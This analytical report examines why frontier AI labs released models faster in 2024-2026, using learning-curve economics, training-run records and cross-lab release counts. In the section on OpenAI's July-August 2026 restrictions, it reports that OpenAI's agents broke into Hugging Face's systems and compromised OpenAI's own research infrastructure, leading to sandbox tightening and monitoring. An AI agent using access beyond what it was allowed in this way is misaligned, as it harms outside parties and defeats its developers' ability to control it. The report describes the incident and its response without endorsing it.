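| 1.8 times | 4% shorter | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| 3 times | 7% shorter | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Instant | 10% shorter | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The share of the work that AI tools speed up matters at least as much as the size of the speed-up. Making half of the work 1.8 times as fast saves more than twice as much time as making a tenth of it instant. None of METR's or Anthropic's tests measures this share, so the effect on development time can still be very uncertain even when the speed-up on a task is measured precisely.

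The share of a researcher's working week spent coding isn't a good substitute, because people do much of their coding while a training run is in progress. Conversely, a small repair can delay everything if the whole team is waiting for it.

People can also change how they divide their time. Kwa's note for METR (2026) gives a formula for how much more a researcher produces when coding gets faster:

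U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If coding took half the time and becomes three times as fast, the researcher produces 1.5 times as much when σ is 0, about 1.7 times as much when it is close to 1, and twice as much when it is 2. So even a lab that knew both the speed-up and the share would need to know how useful the extra code was.

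A speedup measured on one task can be used to set limits on the change in release intervals. If no part of the work becomes more than 1.8 times as fast, development time can fall by at most 44%, and it may not fall at all if the task never holds up a release. Anthropic released models every 55 days on average in 2025. With the same number of models in progress, a lab with that interval could end up releasing every 31 to 55 days. Agents could shorten the interval further by letting the same staff work on more models at once, but METR's and Anthropic's tests don't measure this because they each cover one task or project at a time.

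## Learning-curve studies and training-run records: the case for organisational learning

An experienced team could build models faster than a new one with the same chips and tools, because it would waste less time. Many factories have improved this way, although researchers have sometimes credited experience with gains that came from new equipment. If AI labs learned as fast as aircraft factories, experience could explain about a third of the fall in Anthropic's release interval since 2024. Training runs have become more reliable, but much of that improvement came from software that a new lab could copy.

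### The learning-curve formula

On a learning curve, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the time per unit by the same percentage:

t(n) = t(1) × n^(−b)

Here t(1) is the time the first unit takes, t(n) is the time the nth unit takes and b sets the steepness of the curve. Doubling n multiplies the time by 2^(−b). Engineers name a curve after this multiplier. On an 80% curve, each doubling cuts the time by 20%, and b is about 0.32.

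Suppose a lab's first release takes 120 days. On an 80% curve, release time falls by 20% each time the cumulative number of releases doubles, so the second takes 96 days, the fourth 77 and the eighth 61. Progress slows because each doubling requires twice as many releases as the one before. The lab would get below 60 days at its ninth release, but below 30 only at its 75th.

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the rule in 1936. He had plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the number built, and the points formed a straight line on logarithmic scales. According to Ahern and Ritschel (2025), Wright's rule described the average cost of all the units built so far, whereas the formula above gives the time for each unit. Under Wright's version, if the first release took 120 days and the first two have to average 96, the second can take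 only 72.

Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, urged other industries to plan with the rule and called it "an underlying natural characteristic of organized activity". Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright himself avoided describing his results as a learning curve. Wright's data showed that costs fell as output accumulated, but not that experience was the reason. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that people have often treated the relationship as causal anyway and used it to justify public support for new industries.

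### What factories learn and forget

Some of the best evidence that organisations learn comes from a car plant. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant in the year after a major redesign. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10. They fell by about 19% with each doubling of cumulative output. The plant's equipment stayed essentially the same, so new machines can't explain the improvement.

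Levitt and colleagues also found that defects did not fall with time once they accounted for the number of cars built. Separate audits of finished cars showed a similar improvement, so workers had not just stopped reporting faults.

Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent a week watching the first shift. From the start, the new workers made slightly fewer defects than the first shift. Most of what the plant had learned therefore seems to have been in its procedures and organisation, not in individual workers' skills. Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, found that transfer was substantial but less complete when another plant added a shift.

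Two more versions of the car went into production during the year, and each started with many defects even though the workers had already built thousands of similar cars. When the third version went into production, defects also rose by almost 30% on the version most similar to it, perhaps because engineers had less time for the older one. An AI lab that adds a second line of models could have the same problem.

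An AI lab makes a few models a year and changes each one, so the L-1011 airliner is a closer comparison than a car plant that makes thousands of nearly identical cars a week. Lockheed built only 250 L-1011s between 1970 and 1984, in four versions, and its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the labour hours for every plane. The 112th took about a sixth as many hours as the first, but the hours then rose even as Lockheed gained more experience.

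Benkard considered a strike, the cost of changing the production rate and several other explanations, but none fitted the data well. A model in which the company forgot did:

next month's experience = δ × this month's experience + planes built this month

Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, which means 61% of the company's experience survived a year. Layoffs and staff turnover probably caused much of the loss. Experience also carried over only partly to a later version with a shorter fuselage. He estimated that about 70% of the production tasks were common to both versions.

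Forgetting would give labs that release often an extra advantage. If a lab builds q models a month and keeps a share δ of its experience from one month to the next, its experience settles at about q ÷ (1 − δ), which at Benkard's rate is 25 months' output. That is about eight models for a lab that trains one every quarter and about two for a lab that trains one every year. On an 80% curve, the quarterly lab's development time would be 36% shorter than the yearly lab's. Hugging Face's claim that a team training every quarter improves much faster is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured how fast an AI lab forgets.

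Even for factories, the learning rate is uncertain. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that knowledge gained through production disappeared quickly. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-examined American wartime shipyards with data from the original records and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had. Argote and Epple (1990) report that learning rates also vary widely, with some organisations making remarkable gains and others learning little or nothing. An AI lab might therefore be well above or below an 80% curve.

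### How investment can look like learning

During the Second World War, 16 American shipyards built 2,580 cargo ships to one standard design, the Liberty ship. Economists long treated the programme as some of the best evidence for learning by doing. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 273 days to build and the last of 336 took 48. An 80% learning curve, on which build time falls by 20% with each doubling of output, predicts 42 days for the 336th ship, so practice alone would seem to explain the gain.

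Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, showed that the Calship yard changed a great deal while it was building ships. Calship started its first ships before the yard was finished. The planned berths and their supporting facilities accounted for only a third of total investment. Later spending paid for larger cranes, more welding equipment and more space to assemble sections away from the berths. Earlier studies had measured a yard's capital by its number of berths, which hardly changed, so they attributed the effect of the new equipment to experience.

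Quality also fell. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, which Thompson links to poor supervision and to bonuses that encouraged fast but defective welding. In the 1997 draft, he concluded that learning explained almost none of the gain. In the version he published in 2001, he claimed only that capital investment explains much of it.

Experience may have shown managers which equipment to buy, so some of the apparent effect of investment may have been due to learning. Thompson replies that the yard's major investments immediately followed unexpected increases in orders, such as the one after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Similarly, AI labs may buy chips partly because of what researchers learned from the last model, but they also buy them because investors offer money or customers use more computing.

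William Nordhaus made a more general version of this criticism in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009). He argued that ordinary data on cost and output can't reliably separate learning from technical progress that would have happened anyway. Applied to an AI lab, the problem looks like this. Suppose that development time, W, falls with the number of models built, n, and also with time, t, because chips and tools get better:

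ln W = constant − b × ln n − h × t

If n grows at a steady rate g, then ln n rises in a straight line with t. Someone who plots development time against the number of models built, and ignores the effect of time, will find a slope of

apparent b = b + h/g

A lab could learn nothing from experience and still take 20% less time per model each year because of better chips. If its cumulative number of models also doubled every year, its record would fit an 80% learning curve perfectly. As long as both trends stayed steady, more years of data wouldn't show that the gains came from chips rather than learning.

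Nordhaus also pointed out that causation runs in both directions, since lower costs raise sales and therefore cumulative output. The problem is worse for release counts, because anything that shortens the release interval, including smaller steps between models, makes the count grow faster. A graph of intervals against cumulative releases can therefore slope downwards even if experience has no effect.

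### Learning during a project

Developers can also learn by testing and changing a product before they finish it. *Accelerating adaptive processes* (Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, 1995) studied 72 development projects at 36 computer companies in several countries and compared two ways to speed up a project. A company can treat development as a predictable series of steps and compress it by overlapping the steps, involving suppliers and using computer-aided design. Or it can experiment, with many design iterations, a lot of testing and frequent milestones.

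Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found that experimenting was associated with faster development. Compression was associated with faster development only in mature parts of the industry, where developers knew in advance what they had to do. Planning and rewards for meeting the schedule were ineffective ways to speed up a project. In a follow-up on 29 internet software projects, MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti found that more flexible development was associated with better performance.

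Like the companies that experimented, AI labs run many small tests and change the design in response. Computer-aided design had only a weak effect in the less predictable projects, which suggests that better engineering tools don't always shorten development. However, these were comparisons between projects, and faster teams may have differed in other ways. A new lab could also experiment frequently from its first day, so frequent experiments can explain why a lab is fast without showing that it has become faster through experience.

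The result about overlapping steps applies to steps within one project. It is not evidence against running several projects at once.

### Interruptions during training

Training reports are among the few public records in which AI labs describe the same problem over several years. When one chip fails in a large training run, the whole run may have to stop. Engineers or software replace the faulty machine, load a saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since the last save. The share of time lost is roughly

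time lost per interruption ÷ time between interruptions

A lab can lose less time to failures by having fewer of them or by recovering faster. Having fewer is harder on larger clusters, because a run on twice as many chips of the same reliability stops twice as often.

Meta's *OPT* (2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 newer GPUs, or about one every three hours. Even so, more than 90% of the time was useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

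The chips still failed often in the Llama 3 run, so better hardware isn't the obvious reason. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and Meta had also shortened the time needed to start a job and save its progress. Experience probably helped engineers decide what to automate, but the two reports can't show how much, because the projects had different teams and different chips.

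Those figures also show why a lab can learn a lot without its record appearing to improve. If less than 10% of the time in the Llama 3 run was lost, each interruption took up less than about 19 minutes on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. If each interruption still took up 19 minutes, the lab would lose more than half its time. It would have to recover in about three minutes just to keep the losses at 10%.

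Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports that the share of time spent on useful training in the company's largest job rose from 85% to 97%, although the job used far more chips than earlier ones. Google kept spare copies of the model's state in the memory of other machines instead of relying on copies saved to storage, which made recovery from failures much faster. A run that needs 90 days of useful training takes 106 days at 85% and 93 days at 97%, so the improvement would save about 13 days.

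By 2025, Google could keep a training run going while it replaced a failed group of chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the remaining chips continued at about 97% of normal speed, and that the switch took tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. This figure may not be directly comparable with the 97% in 2023, since the two reports may count useful time differently and the newer run had hardware failures several times an hour. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats that engineers ordered to investigate problems with the model.

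Other interruptions come from the mathematics of training. A model's error can suddenly jump, which engineers call a loss spike, and they may have to return to an earlier saved copy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and credits a change to the method that adjusts the model's parameters. Moonshot published the method, so other labs can use what it learned without going through the same failures.

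The most recent examples also involve coding agents. When an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs in 2026, Claude found the cause in two hours. An engineer with long experience of the cluster might also have been quick, but Anthropic estimated that a person would have needed two to three days, which suggests that the agent was the main reason for the time saved.

Interruptions can explain only a small part of the change in release intervals. A lab that raised its useful training time from 85% to 100% would shorten its runs by 15%, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's release intervals fell by 66% and 75% between 2024 and 2026. Abandoned runs could waste much more time. SmolLM3's developers lost a trillion tokens of training to one fault, and a lab that made a similar mistake in a three-month frontier run could lose weeks. Experience may save more time by preventing these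 failures, but labs rarely publish a list of them.

### How few people could retrain GPT-4

In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a podcast from April 2025, OpenAI staff gave a rough measure of the company's progress. Sam Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4, which had taken hundreds of people. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people. He added that OpenAI had already used methods from the GPT-4.5 project to train GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's ability, with a much smaller team.

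Part of that reduction must come from experience. The staff knew which design worked, which data to use and which faults to expect. But a team in 2025 also had faster chips and two more years of software development. Paino's estimate combines the effects of experience, chips and software, and OpenAI didn't give an estimate for the same people with the chips and software of 2022. His estimate also covers only the number of people, not the number of days, so a team of ten could still have to wait three months for the training run.

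However, labs rarely want to rebuild an old model. GPT-4.5 again needed hundreds of people because it was much larger than GPT-4 and created new problems. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying on the same podcast that the company couldn't have trained the model on "precisely the same stack" of training software it had used for GPT-4. OpenAI therefore had to rebuild some of the tools that incorporated its earlier experience.

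The car plant and Lockheed both had difficulty applying their experience to new versions. If only part of a lab's knowledge carries over to a larger model, experience should speed up point releases more than new base models, because a point release reuses most of the design, data and software. Organisational learning would then contribute to frequent releases partly by reducing the work needed for small updates. A lab could test this by comparing the staff time needed for its first and fifth updates to one base model with that needed for successive base models.

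Rivals can also gain some of what a company learns. Another speaker on the podcast said that a task becomes far easier once people know somebody has done it. Rivals learned from GPT-4's release that a model of that ability was possible, even though OpenAI kept most of the details secret. Researchers who change employers take more detailed knowledge with them.

### Tests and launches that a lab can repeat

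A lab that has released several models should need less time to prepare the next release. The first time it tests whether a model could help with a biological attack, experts have to write questions, agree on a threshold and decide who reviews the results. If this preparation takes 30 days and the tests take five, the first model needs 35 days, while the second needs only five if the lab can reuse everything. The same applies to the software that serves a model to customers and monitors it for errors.

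An evaluation program is a tool, but it may also contain lessons from earlier failures. It is reasonable to credit the tool alone if a new lab could get the same benefit by buying or downloading it. If the program is of little use without people who know how to interpret its results, some of the benefit comes from experience.

A lab also can't reuse a test indefinitely, because stronger models eventually pass nearly every question and the lab has to write harder ones. Anthropic's August 2026 estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, for example, was a more demanding assessment than its February staff survey and may well have taken longer.

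Some delays don't depend on experience. A lab that gives outside testers the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice, for example, can't shorten that period by being better prepared. Repeating procedures probably saves time on a lab's own tests, but the saving can't be measured without figures for the staff-days those tests took on successive models.

### Fitting a learning curve to release intervals

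No published study appears to have fitted a learning curve to AI labs' release intervals, but Segreto's count allows a rough estimate of how steep the curve would have to be. If Anthropic had released two or three flagships by the end of 2023, his averages imply a total of about four by mid-2024 and about 16 by spring 2026. OpenAI's totals are similar, counting from GPT-4. So both labs' experience, measured in flagship releases, doubled about twice between mid-2024 and spring 2026.

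| Lab | Average interval, 2024 | Predicted for 2026 by an 80% curve | Average interval, 2026 | Curve needed to explain the whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 days | 74 days | 29 days | 50% |
| OpenAI | 103 days | 66 days | 35 days | 58% |

Few factories learn at the rates required in the last column. On a logarithmic scale, an 80% learning curve would account for about a third of the fall at Anthropic and two-fifths at OpenAI. OpenAI's share should be lower, because the company had built GPT-3 and other models before 2023 and so has doubled its experience fewer times than assumed in the table.

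Releases may be a poor measure of experience, because labs also learn from experiments and from models they never release. For an 80% curve to explain Anthropic's fourfold fall, its experience would have to have grown about 74-fold in two years. That is impossible if experience means flagships. It might be possible if experience means experiments, because labs now run so many, but then most of the learning would depend on having the chips to run them.

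A proper study would use development times instead of release intervals. It could then estimate

ln W = lab constant − b × ln E − c × ln K − d × ln A − h × t + s × ln G

where W is development time, E is accumulated experience, K is the compute available to the project, A is the use of AI tools, t is calendar time and G is the size of the improvement over the previous model. The coefficient b would measure learning with the other factors held constant. Including G would prevent a series of smaller steps from looking like faster work.

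E, K and A have risen together, so separating their effects would require data from several labs with different histories. Researchers could also compare teams within a lab that received new chips or agents at different times. To measure forgetting, they would need to know when experienced staff left and whether the next project took longer.

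## Comparisons between labs, and what happened when work was interrupted

Compute, tools and experience grew together inside each lab, so comparing labs and studying interruptions to their work are better ways to test the effect of each factor. OpenAI and Anthropic both had interruptions between June and November 2026.

### Whether only two labs sped up

In a June 2026 post on X, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI's effects on work, proposed a test of whether AI can improve itself. Mollick (2026) argued that if it can, even in a very limited way, labs should ship models, products and harnesses more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI "but not for any other labs".

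Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) had made a similar argument in February. OpenAI had just released two versions of Codex, its coding agent, less than two months apart, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. The post suggested that AI models would soon help to update themselves, and that the gap could fall to a month by the third update within a year. OpenAI's release intervals have not fallen steadily since then. The next three were 28 days, 49 days and at least 69 days.

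The day after Mollick's post, the website SwiftAlerts published *Plotting AI model release cadence*, which checked his claim against a count of major releases by five labs.

| Lab | Releases, early 2023 to June 2026 | Annual rate, mid-2026 | Trend according to SwiftAlerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | Rate roughly tripled |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | Rate more than doubled |
| Google | 8 | 4 | Flat through 2025, then a burst in spring 2026 |
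| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | Steady |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | Nothing since April 2025 |

SwiftAlerts concluded that the pattern Mollick described was real but didn't prove the cause. More funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could produce the same pattern. SwiftAlerts also warned that its counts would change if someone else defined a major release differently. It meant to leave out point releases, but its list includes Opus 4.8, which came out six weeks after Opus 4.7.

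The gap between the labs is small enough to be chance. Anthropic made six releases in a year and Google made four, a ratio of 1.5, but the method used earlier for yearly totals gives a 95% range of about 0.4 to 5.3 for that ratio. Google's burst of releases in spring 2026 also weakens the claim that no other lab was speeding up.

The annual rate of zero for Meta is a mistake, because Willison was already writing about a new Meta model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The rate should have been at least 1, which is still the lowest of the five labs.

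A more basic problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic sell their coding agents. Rival labs can use much the same tools, so if agents are very useful, those labs should speed up as well. The developer's own advantage comes from using each model before its release, and from using models that it never sells. Mollick's test can detect only that advantage, and the benefit that agents bring to every lab could be much larger.

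Ranking labs by release rate also gives different leaders from ranking them by capability. In another post, which gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick* summarises, Mollick argued that Meta and xAI had failed to keep up with the frontier and that Chinese labs were months behind. He therefore expected any self-improvement to come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, though Google wasn't one of the two labs he thought were releasing faster.

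### The same test in autumn 2026

Later data make the two leaders look less exceptional. LM Market Cap compares each developer's releases over the last 90 days with its average over the whole time the site has listed its models. The Chinese version of the page, *模型发布速度*, gives each developer's total releases in a snapshot from early November. Dividing that total by the developer's average rate shows roughly how many months the average covers.

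| Developer | Models listed | Months covered | Average per month | Last 90 days, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | 42 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 23 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Google | 45 | 30 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 19 | 16 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | 30 | 14 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Alibaba | 43 | 24 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
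| Moonshot AI | 9 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

On these figures, DeepSeek, Google and Zhipu all sped up more than Anthropic. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic, however, because its average covers only 14 months, while OpenAI's goes back three and a half years. Anthropic was already releasing models much faster in those 14 months than in 2024. The counts are also small, with eight releases from Anthropic and five from DeepSeek in the 90 days, so one or two extra launches would change the order.

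The site also counts small and specialised models, which is how OpenAI reached 20 releases in three months. A count of flagships is closer to what SwiftAlerts measured. Anthropic released five main Claude models in the 12 months to 5 December 2025 and eight Opus and Fable models in the following 12 months. OpenAI went from five to at least seven, not counting the smaller GPT-6 models. Both labs were still speeding up, but by much less than the tripling and doubling that SwiftAlerts found over a longer period.

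Meta was releasing models regularly again. According to LM Market Cap, it followed several versions of Muse Spark with Muse Wonder on 12 October. The site nevertheless labels Meta as slowing down. It lists the company twice, as "Meta" and "meta", and the second entry has nine models at an average of 3.0 a month. That average covers only three months, so it consists mostly of the same recent releases that the site compares with it.

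Mollick may have been right about the first half of 2026, but by the autumn several other developers were also releasing models more often. This fits better with industry-wide causes, such as cheaper computing, published methods and coding agents that anyone can buy, than with a loop that works only inside two companies.

### Compute without frequent releases

Meta is the clearest evidence that a lab needs more than compute to release models often. It had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet it released no new flagship model between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later. Anthropic released at least five in that period.

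The obvious reply is that Meta was reorganising. In mid-2025 it created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, brought in new leaders and hired many researchers from rivals. A reorganisation can delay models because managers may cancel projects, new teams may want to rebuild the training software, and people who knew how the old system worked may leave.

Loss of experience alone would probably not cause a year's delay. If Meta had lost experience as quickly as Lockheed did when it was building airliners, it would have kept 61% of it after a year without a release. On an 80% learning curve, the next model would take only about 17% longer. Even a lab that lost 90% of its experience would take only about twice as long. Cancelled projects and a change of plan are therefore more likely to have caused most of the gap. In either case, the compute explanation needs qualifying, because Meta's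 chips couldn't shorten its release interval while the organisation wasn't ready to use them.

xAI is a similar case. It also had a lot of compute, but Mollick thinks it fell behind, and its release rate in autumn 2026 was below its own short average. By then xAI had agreed to rent a large part of its compute to Anthropic. A lab that was short of chips for its own research would be unlikely to do that, so something else was probably limiting its progress, although it may simply have needed the money.

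### Frequent releases with less compute

Chinese developers show that a lab can release models often without a frontier lab's budget. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to June 2025. Yet in the 90 days to early November 2026, Z.ai released seven models and Anthropic released eight, by LM Market Cap's broad count.

The comparison changes if we count only flagships. Ten Chinese developers released 28 flagships between 1 January and 22 September 2026, an average of one every 95 days per developer. Over the same period, Anthropic averaged one every 33 days and OpenAI one every 44. China's high total therefore comes mainly from having many labs, and the companies with the most compute released flagships two to three times as often as the average Chinese developer. This is what we would expect if more compute allows more frequent releases, although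 Anthropic and OpenAI also had more revenue and earlier access to the best coding agents.

Followers can also make progress more cheaply than leaders. They can copy ideas that worked and train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In data from Tunguz, the best freely downloadable model scored 47.5% as high as the frontier in the first thirteen weeks and 70.9% as high in the last thirteen. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 80% of the frontier score in its best week, in late May 2026. The frontier was also rising over that period, so the downloadable models must have improved faster than the leaders to gain on them.

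This makes it harder to use Chinese labs as a test of the compute explanation. A follower's model depends partly on compute that the leaders used to find out what works. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped publishing results and blocked distillation, these labs might need much larger budgets to keep up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that the two companies have already made distillation significantly harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind. LM Market Cap's release rates show little sign of this, as Z.ai and DeepSeek were still speeding up in the autumn, although a lab can release models more often and still fall behind on capability.

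### Other reasons the leaders may have sped up

Sales at Anthropic and OpenAI also grew very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. This revenue pays for chips and staff, and gives the labs more reason to keep supplying customers with new models. Mollick's two labs would therefore stand out even if coding agents had not helped their research, although the agents also brought in some of the revenue.

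OpenAI's recent history is another reason not to treat frequent releases as a sign of self-improvement. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* quotes Altman as telling TIME magazine that the company had made missteps and that, in pretraining research, "we fell behind where we wanted to be". OpenAI then began to wind down its Sora video app, its Atlas browser and a partnership with Disney, and moved resources to Codex. The interval between its releases kept falling throughout this period. A lab with weak pretraining can still make frequent updates to an existing base model.

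SwiftAlerts mentions two other developments that could help the leading labs. One is Tri Dao's FlashAttention-4, a faster program for one of the main calculations in a language model, which reached 71% utilisation on Nvidia's B200 chips in March 2026. Faster programs shorten training runs and experiments. But rivals can use published methods too, so this kind of progress should speed up the whole industry and can't explain why two labs moved ahead.

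Staff moves are more specific to particular labs. In the week of 19 June, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind most language models, joined OpenAI to lead its architecture research. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. According to SwiftAlerts, talent is moving to the labs that already release models fastest.

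The moves came too late to have caused the acceleration that SwiftAlerts measured, since its count ended the same week. If researchers prefer labs that are already ahead, hiring is partly a result of fast progress. Hiring could still widen the gap later, because people bring knowledge of what their former employer tried and rejected. Google's release rate in the autumn was twice its long-run average, but most of those models were probably already in development when Jumper left, so we can't judge from the figures how much his departure hurt the company.

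### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and then compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down its container service, which provides the isolated software environments used in training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

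Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. OpenAI still had its chips and researchers, so it was the harness that delayed the work during those weeks. This is good evidence that chips and software are complements, at least in the short term. It doesn't show that improving OpenAI's existing software would have sped up training by a similar amount, because losing an essential tool can have a much larger effect than improving it.

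On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous category in its safety policy. It then required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the slowdown may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

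In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase made up for about 85% of the decline. If Astra-class models had an allocation of A before 7 August and the others had O, then

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

which makes O about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of this computing to about a tenth, but the total fell by only about 2%.

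OpenAI's figures cover only certain reinforcement learning workloads, so they don't show what happened to pretraining or the rest of its R&D compute. They also don't show whether the substitute work was as valuable. Researchers presumably thought it was no more useful than work on Astra, since they hadn't done it earlier. Even so, experiments per active researcher reached a record high in the same month, so the restriction on one model clearly didn't leave researchers idle.

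OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the August limits began. That was at most 64 days after GPT-5.6, compared with OpenAI's average of 46 days between releases for the year. If the two-week pause delayed the launch by a full two weeks, Astra would otherwise have come out around 20 August. OpenAI hasn't published its original target date, so the delay could be longer or shorter.

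OpenAI's later releases didn't become less frequent either, probably because it had other models in progress. The episode is also a poor test of the compute explanation, because OpenAI mostly moved chips to other work rather than losing them.

Some of the effects will outlast the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the AI activity it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads, according to The Rundown AI. If every agent were monitored and the number of chips stayed fixed, about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the computing would be left for the agents themselves. OpenAI has also begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. An extra check on every model could permanently add to development time, unlike a two-week pause, though faster testing might make up for it.

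### The suspension of Fable 5

In June, a government order took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, which affected Anthropic's sales but left development largely undisturbed. The company kept its chips, its staff and their knowledge, so the order should have had little effect on the next release whether compute, tools or learning explains the shorter intervals. Consistent with this, Opus 5 came out on 24 July, 57 days after Opus 4.8, and the usual interval between Opus releases is about two months.

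Fable 5.1 took longer, arriving 84 days after Fable 5. The suspension may have contributed, for instance by delaying what Anthropic could learn from customers or occupying staff who would otherwise have prepared the update. But the next Fable interval, which had no interruption, was also fairly long at 69 days. The Fable line has only two intervals, which is too few to tell whether the suspension made a difference.

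### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. On 30 November he announced what the company itself would do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but Anthropic has adopted three measures that could affect its releases:

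- It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the run will start in January at the earliest.
- It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
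- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

The release pause will soon make release dates a less reliable measure of how fast labs finish models. Anthropic had averaged 40 days between releases of its Opus and Fable models. The latest, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November, so the next was due around 19 December. If the pause lasts beyond then, Anthropic's release interval will grow even if it keeps finishing models as fast as before. Several finished models could come out close together once the pause ends. Someone who repeated Mollick's test during the pause would wrongly conclude that self-improvement had stopped at Anthropic.

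The effect of the pretraining delay depends on how the lab uses its chips in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a set of pretraining runs and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers quickly find other uses for chips they can't use as planned.

A lab can also recover part of a delay because its methods keep improving. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, or improved by about 13% every six weeks. A run that would have needed 90 days in November could reach the same result in about 79 days in January. The lab would recover 11 of the 42 lost days, and the final model would still be about a month late.

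The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates a much smaller effect on capabilities. In its model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic is continuing its other research, which can still improve its existing models and the methods it will use in January.

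This estimate is compatible with Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial. Amodei was comparing the delay with one American company's lead over another, while Lifland was estimating when AI would reach a dangerous level. A lab could fall behind its competitors, or release its next flagship model six weeks late, without much changing when AI becomes dangerous.

### What the 14-day wait could show about tools

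The 14-day wait is the most useful of these measures for testing the tools explanation, because Anthropic's capabilities researchers will have to work without the newest model but will keep their chips, colleagues and older coding agents. If new models greatly speed up research, capabilities research should get faster when the wait ends.

Suppose that the new model would make research s times as fast as the best older one. During a wait of w days the lab does work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so it loses

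w × (1 − 1/s) days

If a model speeds up research by 10%, waiting 14 days for it would delay the research by about 1.3 days. The delay would be 6.2 days if the model sped up the whole research process 1.8-fold, as happened with the task in METR's pilot, but few new models are likely to speed up everything a lab does by that much.

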